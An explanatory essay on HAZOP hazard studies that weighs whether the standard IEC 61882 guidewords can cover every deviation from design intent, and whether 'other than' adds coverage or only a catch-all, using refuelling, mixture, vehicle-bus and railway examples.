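# Are the standard HAZOP guidewords sufficient, and what does "other than" add?

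## What are the HAZOP guidewords, and what is claimed for them?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method for working out what could go wrong with a design. A team of engineers and operators takes the design one section at a time and states what that section should do. For each guideword in a short list (no, more, less, reverse and so on), the team then asks how the section could depart from that intention and what would follow. Engineers first used the method in the chemical industry and have since applied it to software, railways, medical devices and written procedures.

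ICI, the British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, which is UK Ministry of Defence guidance, ICI had compared how its divisions reviewed plant designs and concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who sat on the team. It asked its experts in method study, a discipline that questions each step of a job, to devise something more formal. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, says the method began with the design of a phenol plant in 1964 and was first tried in full on a boiler plant in 1968. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977. By then, the explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people, had pushed the rest of the industry towards the technique.

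Crawley still regards HAZOP as a variation on method study, in that the team has a "word picture" of what the plant should achieve and challenges each part of it with a guideword. So the list seems to come from a way of questioning a statement rather than from a catalogue of how plants fail.

### How a study runs

The reference text is IEC 61882, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2001. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces it word for word as the British national standard. A study under IEC 61882 starts by dividing the system into parts, which process engineers usually call nodes. A part is the section the team examines at one time, such as a length of pipework or one step in a procedure. Parts are smaller where the system is complex or the hazard is high.

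For each part, the team agrees on the design intent, which is the behaviour the designers want or have specified, and breaks it into elements. An element is an essential feature of the part, such as the material that goes in, what happens to it, its source or its destination. Elements can have properties called characteristics, such as temperature, pressure or composition. Process engineers tend to call both elements and characteristics "parameters". IEC acknowledges that the choice of elements is partly subjective, since several sets may work.

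A deviation is any departure from the design intent, and a guideword is a word or phrase that names one type of deviation. At this stage, the study leader pairs a guideword with an element or characteristic, and the team asks whether the pair describes something that could credibly happen. If it does, they look for its causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and agree what to do about it. They repeat this for each guideword before moving to the next element.

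IEC lists seven basic guidewords and four more for timing and order. The examples below come from BSI's text and cover a process plant and a programmable electronic system (such as a computer-based controller).

| Guideword | Meaning | Process plant | Programmable electronic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the design intent | No flow | No data or control signal passes |
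| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data passes at a higher rate than intended |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data passes at a lower rate than intended |
| As well as | Qualitative modification or increase | Impurities; another operation runs at the same time | An additional or spurious signal |
| Part of | Qualitative modification or decrease | Only part of a fluid transfer takes place | Incomplete data or control signals |
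| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Reverse flow; reverse chemical reaction | Normally not relevant |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material | Incorrect data or control signals |
| Early | Relative to clock time | Cooling or filtration happens early | Signals arrive too early by the clock |
| Late | Relative to clock time | Cooling or filtration happens late | Signals arrive too late by the clock |
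| Before | Relating to order or sequence | Mixing or heating comes too early in a sequence | Signals arrive too early in a sequence |
| After | Relating to order or sequence | Mixing or heating comes too late in a sequence | Signals arrive too late in a sequence |

Some of these guidewords are close in meaning. *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a technical note from the American process-safety consultancy Primatech, distinguishes four of them by how much of the intention is achieved. "No" means that none of it is achieved and nothing else happens. "Part of" means that some of it is achieved, and "as well as" means that all of it is achieved, along with something extra. "Other than" means that none of it is achieved and something quite different happens, although the phrase is also used more broadly for whatever the other guidewords leave out.

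The pairings form a matrix, with guidewords down one side and elements along the other. A team can fill it column by column or row by row, and IEC expects either order to give the same results in principle. Many cells stay empty because the pairing means nothing ("no temperature" is the usual example). Crawley prints a matrix for piping and oil circulation during offshore drilling, with fifteen parameters and seven guideword columns, and marks 39 of the 105 cells as worth discussing. He marks "other than" for two of the fifteen parameters, flow and settling. His columns omit "part of" and the four timing words in IEC's list, and add "change".

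Under full recording, the recorder writes down the result of every cell, including those where the team found no problem. Recording by exception keeps only the problems and follow-up actions. The document is much shorter, but IEC warns that it gives no evidence of how thorough the study was. A missing row could mean that the team considered the deviation and dismissed it, or that nobody thought of it.

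### A refuelling line

In the Ministry of Defence guidance's worked example, a supply vessel pumps fuel oil through a filter and a flexible hose into another ship's tank, at 500 litres a minute and no more than 3 bar above atmospheric pressure. There are manual valves on either side of the pump. The crew measure the tank levels with a dipstick, and start and stop the pump with a local pushbutton.

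The log sheet lists three causes of "no flow". If someone has left the valve at the pump's inlet closed, the pump is starved of liquid and may break, leaking oil into the sea. The safeguards are the operators' training and the stop button, and the recommendation is a cut-out that stops the pump when it runs dry. The other two causes, a closed outlet valve and a blocked line or filter, make the pump overheat. Under "reverse flow", fuel can siphon back out of the hose and spill when a sailor disconnects it at the ship, so the recommendation is a non-return valve. "More flow" has one listed cause, a burst hose or transfer pipe, which discharges fuel into the sea. The hose and pipework are rated at 7 bar, well above the pump's maximum, but the sheet still lists a spill-response procedure and a review of the ship's firefighting equipment as recommendations.

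The sheet lists only those three deviations, which is enough for a teaching example, but the other guidewords are easy to apply. "As well as" could mean water in the fuel, "other than" could mean the wrong grade of fuel, and "before" could mean starting the pump before the hose is coupled.

"Late" is more interesting because it leads to an overflow. The receiving tank holds 20 cubic metres, so at 500 litres a minute an empty one fills in 40 minutes. The supply tank holds 50 cubic metres, and nothing in the description stops the pump except a person who has noticed the level. If that person is late, the receiving tank overflows. A team could also have found this overflow through "more flow" by taking flow to mean the total quantity that moves, which Primatech says is a legitimate reading. The ministry's sheet has no such entry. IEC asks teams to write down every sensible interpretation of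 a cell before they start, and to add cross-references where two cells lead to the same place. The example shows why this is useful, since much of what a guideword turns up depends on how the team interprets the parameter paired with it.

### From a guarantee to a better chance

Published claims for the list vary widely in strength. The ministry makes the strongest, that the guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems" while leaving room for imagination. The same guidance lists as disadvantages that HAZOP is best suited to process hazards, needs modification for other kinds, and concentrates on single failures. Combinations of events may therefore need another method, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The claim and the disadvantages are hard to reconcile, because a list that ensured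 coverage of all possible problems would not need a second method to catch those with two causes.

Primatech claims that "any conceivable deviation from design intent can be generated" by applying a standard guideword to a process parameter, and calls this the power of the method. The claim covers deviations, a narrower category than problems. Primatech also warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a ready-made set will probably miss important ones. It says the main difficulty is stating the design intent fully and then generating a complete set of deviations from it.

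IEC claims much less for the guidewords. In BSI's text, their role is to stimulate imaginative thinking and focus the discussion, "thereby maximizing the chances of study completeness". IEC's stated limitations include that no study can guarantee to find every hazard or operability problem, and that the safety of a complex system should not rest on HAZOP alone. IEC adds that success depends greatly on the leader's ability and the team's experience. More or less the same complaint led ICI to look for a formal method.

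These claims concern two kinds of coverage. Primatech claims logical coverage, meaning that every possible deviation falls under at least one guideword. The ministry claims perfect search coverage, meaning that the team actually spelled out and examined every hazardous deviation. IEC claims only an improvement in the share of hazardous deviations examined this way.

A list of guidewords can have a place for every deviation (perfect logical coverage) and still do little to help a team think of them (poor search coverage). Primatech's own examples show the gap. Some liquids can polymerise as they flow, and the solid blocks the pipe. An engineer who knows this can file it under "as well as flow", but one who doesn't has only that phrase, which Primatech concedes is not meaningful as it stands, and has to ask what else could be happening in the pipe. Primatech's advice on choosing the right guideword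 also starts from a deviation the team has already thought of. If the team is considering a missing component, the attribute at stake is composition and some of the intention survives, so the word is "part of". This is a good test of whether the list has a place for everything, but it shows little about whether a team with only the list would have thought of the missing component.

These sources offer little support for their claims. The ministry cites no study, Primatech argues from examples, and IEC's claim is modest enough to need little support.

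Crawley, who co-wrote the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide to HAZOP practice, assumes that studies miss some problems. He observes that some problems come up under two different cells, and offers a rough model in which a team that misses a problem at one cell with probability F misses it at both with probability F². If F were 0.3, the team would miss the problem at both cells 9 per cent of the time. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful when the same people, with the same gaps in their knowledge, examine both cells. Overlap between guidewords may still help a team find problems, even though it makes the classification less tidy.

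### What completeness would take

IEC also wrote in the 2001 standard that for a study to identify hazards comprehensively, the elements and their characteristics must cover all relevant aspects of the design intent, and the guidewords must "cover all deviations".

Whether the elements cover the intent depends on the drawings and documents, and on how the team reads them. A HAZOP considers only what appears on the design representation. IEC warns that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions and rarely mention severe vibration, water hammer, voltage surges, ageing or corrosion. In the refuelling example, if the team does not list the grade of fuel as a characteristic, they will not pair a guideword with it, and a better list of guidewords would not help.

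IEC requires the guidewords to cover all deviations, and the sufficiency of the list depends on whether they do. IEC does not state that the eleven words meet this requirement, and the surrounding provisions suggest that the committee was not sure they always would. According to BSI's text, the words have a number of interpretations. The leader has to test the proposed list against the system and confirm that it is adequate. The choice needs care, because a word that is too specific may limit discussion and one that is too general may fail to focus it. A team may also add its own words.

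IEC's only rule about additional guidewords is that the team must identify them before the examination begins. IEC doesn't explain the rule, but an obvious reason is that a guideword added halfway through a study would be applied only to the later parts, unless the team went back. An outsider can at least check the record, cell by cell, against a list fixed in advance.

Meeting both conditions would still not be enough, since IEC describes them only as necessary. HAZOP examines parts one at a time, but a serious hazard sometimes involves an interaction between several parts. For those cases, IEC refers the team to other techniques, such as fault trees.

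### A specific set becomes an example

The 2001 edition of the standard covered studies "utilizing the specific set of guide words defined in this document". The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers studies "using guide words". Its introduction refers to "a set" of guidewords instead of a "core set", and the titles of the two tables that list the words now begin with "Example of". IEC's summary of the significant changes lists only clearer terminology and a better case study, so the committee apparently did not regard the looser wording as a change of substance. (In the new terminology, "element" became "property", and HAZOP identifies risks instead of hazards.) The standard still defines a guideword as a word that names a specific type of deviation.

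The 2016 edition is still current. IEC withdrew the previous edition on 10 March 2016, the day the new one came out, and according to IEC's catalogue the text should stay unchanged until 2028. The responsible committee met in Vienna in December 2024. *IEC Standards Technical Committee (TC) 56 Dependability*, a notice from the UK's Safety and Reliability Society (SARS), lists five standards then in development, none of them on HAZOP. The list may not be complete, but as of October 2026 there is no public sign of a third edition or a draft of one.

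Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) describes the smaller changes, several of which affect coverage. The first edition excluded activities that do not appear on the design representation, while the second says they "might not always be considered". To partly address this gap, the team can apply additional, non-specific guidewords such as access and maintenance, and can finish with a "common sense check" against a checklist. After each part, the leader also invites the team to consider matters like isolation, control, noise and lighting.

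By contrast, another addition has the leader generally decide beforehand which pairings of guideword and property apply, to save the team's time. Primatech accepts this as standard practice but wants the team to be free to propose more pairings, and notes that American regulators may cite companies that don't allow this. It also has a low opinion of the new case study, which covers a procedure for sounding train horns in a stabling yard, and says the study confuses guidewords with deviations.

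The first edition defined a set of guidewords, so one could ask whether that set covered all deviations. Now that the second edition lets the leader of each study choose a list, any claim of completeness has to be made for that list and that system. In practice the guidewords have hardly changed. Primatech's table of the standard guidewords, published two years after the second edition, still has the same seven with the same meanings.

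## Can the standard guidewords describe every possible deviation?

Primatech claims that combining a standard guideword with a process parameter can generate any conceivable deviation. This is a matter of logic, so one can check it without running a study. For a quantity with an intended range, such as pressure, the standard guidewords cover every deviation. For a mixture of ingredients, they miss most of the possible deviations if the team reads each word strictly, and none if the team reads them loosely. But loose reading makes full coverage so easy that it is little evidence in favour of the list.

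In what follows, "other than" has its strict meaning of complete substitution, since the broader use would settle the question by definition.

### Quantities with an intended range

Suppose the pressure in a hose should stay between 2 and 3 bar. Any pressure is below 2, above 3 or within that range, so a wrong pressure is always either "less" or "more". The same holds for temperature, level, speed, voltage and anything else that has a single value on an ordered scale at a given moment, provided someone has stated the range.

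"No" is logically redundant here, because zero flow is also less flow than intended. "Reverse" is redundant too if engineers give flow a sign, since backward flow is then negative and so less than intended. But a logically redundant guideword can still improve the search. A team that hears "less flow" will probably think of a clogged filter or a half-closed valve, while "reverse" is much more likely to bring to mind the siphoning in the refuelling example.

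### Mixtures

Suppose a vessel should contain A and B, but a third substance, C, could get in. (This example and the counts that follow are made up for illustration.) If only the presence or absence of each substance matters, the contents can be wrong in seven ways.

| Contents | Single guideword that describes them |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A only | Part of |
| B only | Part of |
| C only | Other than |
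| A, B and C | As well as |
| A and C | None |
| B and C | None |

If the vessel contains A and C but not B, "part of" describes the missing B but not the added C. "As well as" covers the C, but Primatech's definition requires all of the intention to be achieved. To describe this deviation, the team has to use both guidewords and relax the definition of "as well as".

These mixed cases soon outnumber the rest. With m intended substances and k possible unintended ones, there are 2ᵐ⁺ᵏ − 1 wrong outcomes. An outcome is mixed if it includes some but not all of the intended substances (2ᵐ − 2 ways) and at least one unintended substance (2ᵏ − 1 ways), so there are (2ᵐ − 2)(2ᵏ − 1) mixed outcomes. For three intended substances and five unintended ones, that is 6 × 31 = 186 out of 255, or 73 per cent. The strict words cover the other 69: one under "no", six under "part of", and 31 each under "as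 well as" and "other than".

These are counts, not probabilities, and most of the 186 are bizarre, with several contaminants arriving at once. But they also include ordinary mistakes, such as an operator picking up a drum of C instead of B. Three intended substances and five unintended ones give 15 single swaps of this kind. Each has one cause, so a team can't dismiss them as double failures.

A team can avoid mixed outcomes by treating each ingredient, rather than the whole mixture, as an element. Then m is 1, 2ᵐ − 2 is zero, and "other than B" describes the swapped drum exactly. Primatech similarly applies "other than" to the maintenance step "replace gasket" and gets an incorrect gasket specification. Someone has still replaced the gasket, so part of the intention has been achieved, and the substitution is complete only if the team is studying the specification itself. Whether the strict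 words leave a gap therefore depends on how finely the team divides the design, which IEC concedes is partly subjective.

The finer division makes dangerous combinations easier to miss. If B normally neutralises C, a missing B is harmless on its own, and so is a little C, but the two together are dangerous. They now fall in separate cells of the matrix, and a team that works through it one cell at a time has no particular reason to combine them.

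### Two words are enough

If the team reads "part of" as "something intended is missing" and "as well as" as "something unintended is present", regardless of what else is in the mixture, those two guidewords cover every wrong mixture. A mixture with nothing missing and nothing extra is the intended one, so every other mixture must lack something, contain something extra, or both. Of the 255 wrong outcomes above, 224 lack something, 248 contain something extra, and 217 do both.

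So only two of the list's seven basic words are needed to cover mixtures logically. Logical coverage is easy to achieve, since the single phrase "not as intended" would cover mixtures, quantities and everything else.

A team could write one entry under each of the two words, "B missing" and "C present as well", and stop there, having examined two of the 255 outcomes. If all 255 were hazardous, its search coverage would be below 1 per cent, even though its list had perfect logical coverage. The words also don't identify the unintended substances. Someone had to list those five from knowledge of what the neighbouring tanks hold, what the cleaners use and what the supplier has delivered by mistake before.

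*Case Study*, a textbook chapter, shows the same thing happening in practice. It analyses a car's communications bus, the shared line on which sensors, controllers and brakes exchange messages, and applies fourteen guidewords to the content of a message. "More", "less", "part of", "reverse" and "other than" all lead to much the same entry, "corrupted", which the chapter defines as content that differs from what the sender put in. That definition covers every possible error in content, but it also puts a harmless change in the same category as an order to steer left that arrives as an order to steer right.

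The chapter treats the guidewords as hints and uses HAZOP mainly "to provoke thought". Before it reaches the guidewords, a general discussion of what could happen to a message has already identified lost messages, corrupted messages and messages that nobody sent. Applying the fourteen guidewords to a message's size then reveals nothing new. However, "where else", which isn't one of IEC's eleven guidewords, adds the case of a message that reaches the wrong receiver.

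Haugen and Rausand make a similar distinction in *Risk Assessment*, their course slides at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The team leader uses guidewords and parameters to trigger discussion, and is separately responsible for ensuring that the analysis is complete. This second responsibility would be unnecessary if the guidewords guaranteed that the team considered every possible deviation.

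### Time and order

When an event has one intended time, its actual time is another ordered quantity. The event happens early, late or on time, and if it never happens, the guideword is "no". "Early", "late" and "no" cover everything that can go wrong with the timing of a single event.

"Before" and "after" concern sequence. Five steps can be put in 119 wrong orders, and each of these puts at least one step ahead of the step that should come immediately before it. If every step came after its proper predecessor, the whole order would be right. Applying "before" to the four neighbouring pairs is therefore enough for all 119, and "after" describes the same inversions in terms of the other step. "No" applies if a step is missing, and "as well as" applies if there is an extra one.

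In *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin study a car's communications bus using a longer list, which merges the Royal Society of Chemistry's guidewords with those in a book on software HAZOP by Redmill, Chudleigh and Catmur. The Society's list adds "faster", "slower" and "where else" to IEC's eleven. It defines both "before" and "after" as a step, or part of it, happening out of sequence, which fits the point that one of them would be enough. As printed, it defines "faster" as a step done "with the right timing", which is presumably a mistake, since that can't be a deviation.

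Other aspects of time fit the list once someone has named them as characteristics:

- **Duration.** If cooling starts on time and goes on too long, its start is neither early nor late. The team can treat the end of cooling as a separate event that comes late, or apply "more" to the duration.
- **Rate.** IEC already files data that passes too quickly under "more", so "faster" is a convenience.
- **Repetition.** A step that an operator performs twice is "more" applied to the number of times, or "as well as" applied to the step.

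Oscillation within limits is harder to describe. Suppose the pressure in the hose swings between 2.1 and 2.9 bar ten times a second. The swings may eventually crack the hose, but the pressure never leaves the intended range, so neither "more pressure" nor "less pressure" applies. The deviation is in how the pressure changes over time, and the team can describe it only by adding a characteristic, such as the frequency or size of the fluctuations, to which "more" can then be applied.

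Stuphorn and colleagues include a characteristic of this kind, jitter, which is the variance in transmission time among messages of the same type. They also give a transmission a deadline, a period and a latency (the time it takes to cross the network). Every message could meet its deadline while the jitter was still too great for a controller that relies on regular updates. The analysis in *Case Study* has no jitter at its first level, but a similar issue arises when it applies the timing words to a deadline. Doing so suggests that a message can also come too soon, so the chapter replaces the deadline with an interval that has an earliest and a latest time. It then adds two deviations, a message outside the interval and a message partly outside it. It also uses "partly attached" for a device that keeps losing and regaining its connection, which extends "part of" from a missing portion of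 a thing to a missing portion of the time.

### Trading guidewords for characteristics

In each of these cases, a team that lacks a guideword can add a characteristic instead. "Faster" is "more" applied to rate, "where else" is "other than" applied to destination, and "late" is "more" applied to the time of arrival. Conversely, because IEC's list includes "early" and "late", a team doesn't have to list start time as a separate characteristic of every step. The length of a guideword list is therefore a poor measure of its coverage unless one also knows which characteristics the team will pair with it.

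This creates a problem for Primatech's claim. When a vessel contains the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, Primatech warns against generating the deviation by applying "part of" to composition, and says the actual parameter is the ratio of materials. "Other than" applies to that ratio, as do "more" and "less", and even "reverse" if someone has swapped the two proportions. This advice is sensible, but, as with the missing component, it starts from the deviation and adds the new parameter afterwards.

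The standard guidewords can describe every deviation if the team may add a parameter for any deviation it thinks of, but that makes the claim nearly trivial. The team could add "conformity to the design intent" as a parameter, apply "no" to it, and cover every deviation in a single cell. If the team fixes its parameters in advance, the claim is no longer trivial, but it is false in general. For example, a list with temperature and pressure but no ratio has no natural place for the wrong proportions. Some parameter works for each deviation, but it doesn't follow that one list of parameters works for all of them. A HAZOP team needs such a list because it has to know which cells to fill before it knows what it will find in them.

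Stuphorn and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the possible deviations depend on the characteristics paired with the guidewords. Their first description of the bus had three kinds of object, ten properties and one relation, or 14 elements. They report pairing these with 13 guidewords to get 182 possible deviations, although their table lists 14 words. After interpreting the deviations, they found that 59 made sense.

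They then tried to write each deviation in a semi-formal notation using only the terms in the description. "Information is reversely transmitted", for example, became a statement that a device's output is the inverse of its input. They did this mainly to find deviations that differed only in wording, but it also exposed gaps in the description. At first, they could write only 32 per cent of the deviations this way. They extended the description twice, until it had six objects, 45 properties and three relations, and the share rose to 84 and then 95 per cent.

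The description grew from 14 elements to 54, a large increase given that the first version was supposed to cover the system. The guidewords had prompted deviations that the team could describe in English but not in its own model of the bus, and the team fixed the model mostly by adding properties. However, the 95 per cent is a share of the deviations the analysts had already generated, so it doesn't measure how many they never thought of. Word lists based on a theory of how a component or service fails try to settle the characteristics and the words together, which leaves less room for one to prompt changes in the other.

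### "Reverse", and values with no order

"Reverse" has a meaning only where the intended behaviour has a definite opposite. Fluid can flow the wrong way through a pipe, and some chemical reactions can run backwards. The guideword also works for objects with an orientation. Primatech, for example, applies "reverse" to "replace check valve" to describe a valve installed backwards.

*Case Study* finds little meaning in reversing the size of a message, since size has no opposite. Reversing the content is more debatable. The chapter suggests that a receiver that identifies each value by its position could misread every value in a reordered message. Labelling each value removes the problem. Whether "reverse" makes sense for a message therefore depends on its format, and a team could miss this if it crossed out the cell because IEC calls the word normally irrelevant to programmable systems.

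When a parameter has only two possible values, such as left and right, "reverse" and "other than" describe the same deviation. If it has three or more values with no order among them, only "other than" applies, along with "no" if the value can be missing. Fuel grade is an example, because diesel is neither more nor less than petrol, and isn't its opposite or a part of it.

How much "other than" helps in such cases depends on whether anyone can list the alternatives. The transmissions that Stuphorn and colleagues studied have two modes, clock-triggered and event-triggered, so "other than the intended mode" leaves one possibility to examine. If a depot stocks twelve grades of fuel, the team can use the eleven wrong ones as a checklist. Where nobody can write such a list, as with free text, the phrase logically covers every wrong value but gives no guidance on where to start.

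### Attempts to prove completeness

Several researchers have tried to formalise the completeness of a hazard analysis. One of the earliest was J. R. Taylor at Risø, the Danish atomic energy laboratory. In *A formalisation of failure mode analysis of control systems*, Taylor (1973) describes a system as connected components, each with a logical statement that relates its inputs and state to its outputs. An event is a change that makes a previously false statement true. An analyst or a computer can deduce the event at a component's output from an event at its input, and repeat this through the whole system.

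Taylor's example is a compressed-air supply with a safety valve. If the valve sticks shut, there is no observable effect, because no air passes through it in normal operation. In Taylor's method, this fault is a hidden change of state. If the contacts of the motor's relay later weld together, the compressor keeps running and the pressure rises above one and a half times the valve's opening pressure, which counts as costly damage in the model. HAZOP tends to miss this kind of combination because neither failure is serious without the other.

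Taylor defines a complete analysis as one that traces all possible sequences of events through a model, for one, two or more simultaneous failures. The analyst supplies the failures, and the method deduces their consequences. Taylor doesn't prove that any list of failures is complete, and he doesn't use guidewords. His method of deduction finds every conclusion of the relevant form when the statements contain only logical symbols, but he says that complete methods are generally not possible once the statements include numbers and sets. Above all, an analysis is "complete only with respect to a particular plant model". In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), Taylor later examined the completeness of a risk analysis procedure during the construction and operation of a real chemical plant. There he required analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which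 they hadn't investigated.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, challenges the guidewords more directly in *Ontological Analysis* (Ladkin, 2005). He raises what he calls the completeness question, which is whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. He says that analysts cannot answer it with either HAZOP or FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis, in which they examine how each component can fail). He proposes listing every object, property and relation in the description of a system, which together form a small logical language, and then looking for all the hazards that this language can express. The analyst starts with a description so simple that its adequacy is close to obvious, then adds detail in small steps, with a proof at each step.

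Ladkin uses HAZOP to find the hazards within each language, so his method still depends on the guidewords. He argues that the formal list makes the gaps in the process explicit. He calls the claim that it deals with those gaps in practice one of three "core beliefs" on which the method rests.

The method, later called ontological hazard analysis, had its best result with the rules that German branch railways use to keep trains apart without signals. Bernd Sieker began with two trains, one block of track and three relations: a train is in the block, may occupy it under central control, or may occupy it under local control. The textbook chapter *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* reports that any statement in these terms is equivalent to one of 256, that logic reduces these to a couple of dozen, and that six of those are identified as safety requirements using knowledge of railways.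 Later steps refine the six requirements into program code, with proofs.

The figure of 256 is puzzling, because three relations and two trains give six elementary statements, which can be combined into 2⁶⁴ statements, no two of which are logically equivalent. Three elementary statements would give 256. The enumeration presumably restricts the form of the statements in some way, and the chapter leaves the details to Sieker's doctoral thesis.

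Even if the enumeration is sound, it shows only that the six requirements are complete relative to what can be expressed in the language. Stuphorn and colleagues set the conditions that the number of distinct statements must be finite and small enough for engineers to consider every one, that all the users must be able to agree which statements are safety requirements, and that those requirements must be sufficient. The last two are judgements that no proof can supply. They also write that it is "by no means the case" that this can be done for every example, and that the starting description probably has to be very simple.

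It also gives an example of what a language can leave out. A diagram of a pressure tank shows the tank, its pipes, its valves and a sensor, so the analyst can list ruptured pipes, closed valves and high pressures. But a weak riveted joint might also cause the tank to burst at a pressure it should withstand. The diagram shows no joints, and the language has no way to express a deviation in the riveting.

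The railway result does not show that a list of guidewords is complete. *Case Study* remarks that HAZOP turned out to be "entirely superfluous" there, because the analysts could enumerate the statements directly. In the bus analysis they did use guidewords, but they had no such proof of completeness. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), process-safety researchers outside this tradition, state in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness.

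Ladkin finds it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard analysis teams spend so much time discussing it. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) advises teams to state an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that they have met it, and then ask which phenomena it doesn't cover. He recalls a case that shows why that last question is needed. Daniel Jackson, a software researcher, had used formal analysis to show that a worked example in a book by Nancy Leveson had an incomplete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied ontological hazard analysis to the same example and found features that Jackson had also missed.

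## Does "other than" keep the claim of coverage or empty it?

"Other than" can mean complete substitution (the strict reading) or any deviation that the other guidewords leave out (the residual reading). The residual reading completes the list but names no new deviation, so a claim of full coverage depends on how well the team searched one large, undefined category. A poor search misses little if few hazards fall into that category, but if most do, the team can miss more than half of the hazards and still fill in every cell of the worksheet.

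### Complete substitution

The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a short guide to the method, gives the strict definition, as IEC and Primatech do.

IEC's first worked example applies the definition with some care. Pumps feed materials A and B into a reactor, which can explode unless A is always in excess. The team studies the line that carries A. In BSI's text, a leaking valve or gland goes under "as well as", because A reaches the surroundings as well as the reactor. A fractured line goes under "other than", because nothing reaches the reactor. For the leak, the team wants the flow sensor as close to the reactor as possible, while for the fracture it wants a trip that responds fast enough to prevent an explosion.

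A later example uses "other than" more loosely. It concerns a train's protection equipment, which triggers the emergency brake when the train exceeds its safe speed. For the tachometer, the worksheet has an entry for "other than correct speed", with the consequence that the system may show the wrong speed. A wrong reading is either too high, which makes the train brake for no reason, or too low, which may let it run too fast without braking. The worksheet has no entry for "more speed" or "less speed". IEC says that it has simplified its examples and doesn't claim that this one is complete, so the omission isn't evidence that a real study missed a hazard. But the example does use "other than" for deviations that "more" and "less" already cover, even though the same document defines "other than" as complete substitution.

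### Anything else

The residual reading turns "other than" into a catch-all. This reading and the substitution reading both appear in a single row of *Table 4.14 Guide Words for HAZOP Studies* (2004), from a US Department of Energy handbook. The row gives the meaning as "complete substitution", but its first example is "what may happen other than normal continuous operation", followed by start-up, normal and emergency shutdown, maintenance, testing and sampling. The second example, a transfer from the wrong source or to the wrong destination, is an ordinary substitution.

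Start-up doesn't fit the definition next to it. The designers intend the plant to start, so a plant that is starting up has not departed from the design intent. Start-up has its own design intent, and the plant can depart from that too.

The most likely reason start-up is listed under "other than" is that HAZOP originally had nowhere else for it. Crawley writes that the ICI division that developed HAZOP specialised in large continuous plants and intended the method to examine their steady state. When the offshore industry adopted HAZOP in the late 1970s, teams still mostly studied the steady state. Crawley says this was easy to correct by discussing the start-up sequence as a case of low flow, which revealed temperature changes and mixed flows of gas and liquid. A team can therefore cover start-up with the ordinary guidewords if someone remembers to raise it.

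The use of "other than" to mean "what else?" may also come from the questions that HAZOP grew out of, which nobody had to define as categories. According to Lihou, in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, the 1977 guide drew on a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI's pharmaceuticals division. Before that, Elliott and Owen of ICI's Mond division had proposed examining a design by asking what, how, when and where, with "why?" to stimulate further thought. "What else?" fits that kind of questioning better than the formal definition of "other than" does.

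IEC, in BSI's text, instead lists start-up, standby, normal operation, normal shutdown and emergency shutdown as operating states that a team can study separately. Suppose a part has the four elements that IEC suggests (material, activity, source and destination) and the team applies the seven basic guidewords. The team then has 28 combinations to check for normal operation and 112 for the other four states. DOE's reading replaces those 112 with four, one "other than" for each element. Many of the 112 would be meaningless, but they include reverse flow during an emergency shutdown, which a team asked only about "other than normal operation" would have to think of unaided.

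The University of Auckland keeps the strict definition and moves commissioning, start-up, shutdown and breakdown to a separate "overview" list, which the team considers after going through the plant line by line. Its detailed list for each node has concrete entries such as impurities, two-phase flow and reactions, and no "other than".

At the opposite extreme, the checklist in Giri's (2013) blog post, *Hazop Study Guideword Checklists*, gives start-up and maintenance their own headings and uses "other" only as the chairman's opportunity to ask for any further concerns. A blog post is poor evidence of common practice, but this entry shows plainly what a pure catch-all requires of a team.

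### Five answers to one question

Even people who agree on the definition of "other than" list different deviations under it. Primatech derives "chemical reaction" from both "as well as flow", where the reaction happens while the material flows, and "other than flow", where it happens instead of flow. This distinction is clear on paper but harder to apply to a pipe where the liquid gradually polymerises. That event could begin as "as well as flow" and end as "other than flow", and once the pipe has blocked, many engineers would call it "no flow".

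Other organisations interpret "other than" differently. Hydro Tasmania (2026), the Australian electricity company, takes "other than flow" to mean misdirected flow, caused by an open bypass, cross tie, sample line or drain. A table from the University of Idaho gives "deviating material". The table below compares these with the more general examples from BSI and DOE.

| Organisation | Meaning of "other than" for a flow or transfer | What has changed |
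|---|---|---|
| Primatech | A chemical reaction happens instead | The activity |
| Hydro Tasmania | Misdirected flow | The destination |
| University of Idaho | Deviating material | The material |
| BSI | Transfer of the wrong material | The material |
| DOE | Transfer from the wrong source or to the wrong destination | The source or destination |

All these answers are reasonable, because "flow" combines a material, an activity, a source and a destination, and any of them can change. Separating the four elements gives each question its own cell, whereas a team that treats flow as one parameter could write down one of these answers, consider the cell filled, and never ask the other questions.

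The boundaries between "other than" and neighbouring cells are also loose. An open drain usually diverts only some of the flow, so IEC's treatment of the leaking valve would put it under "as well as". The Idaho table has contamination under "part of" and deviating concentration under "as well as", which looks like a swap, since contamination adds something. The time row appears to have the same swap, with missing actions under "as well as" and extra actions under "part of". Its entry for "other than" is "wrong time", which "too late" and "too soon" in the same row already cover.

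Filing a deviation under the wrong guideword does no harm to a study if the team examines the deviation anyway, but it weakens the record as evidence of coverage. An auditor who sees an entry in the "other than" cell can't infer which deviations the team considered there, or which ones it assumed would be covered under another guideword.

### Where the burden goes

A claim to have examined every hazardous deviation requires complete logical coverage and complete search coverage. On the strict reading, logical coverage can fail. In the earlier example of a vessel that should contain A and B, no single strict guideword describes a mixture of A and C. The residual reading closes this gap by definition, because any deviation that fits no other guideword falls under "other than". But this adds no information about the vessel. The search can still miss a deviation that the strict list would have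 left out, so the claim now depends entirely on the search.
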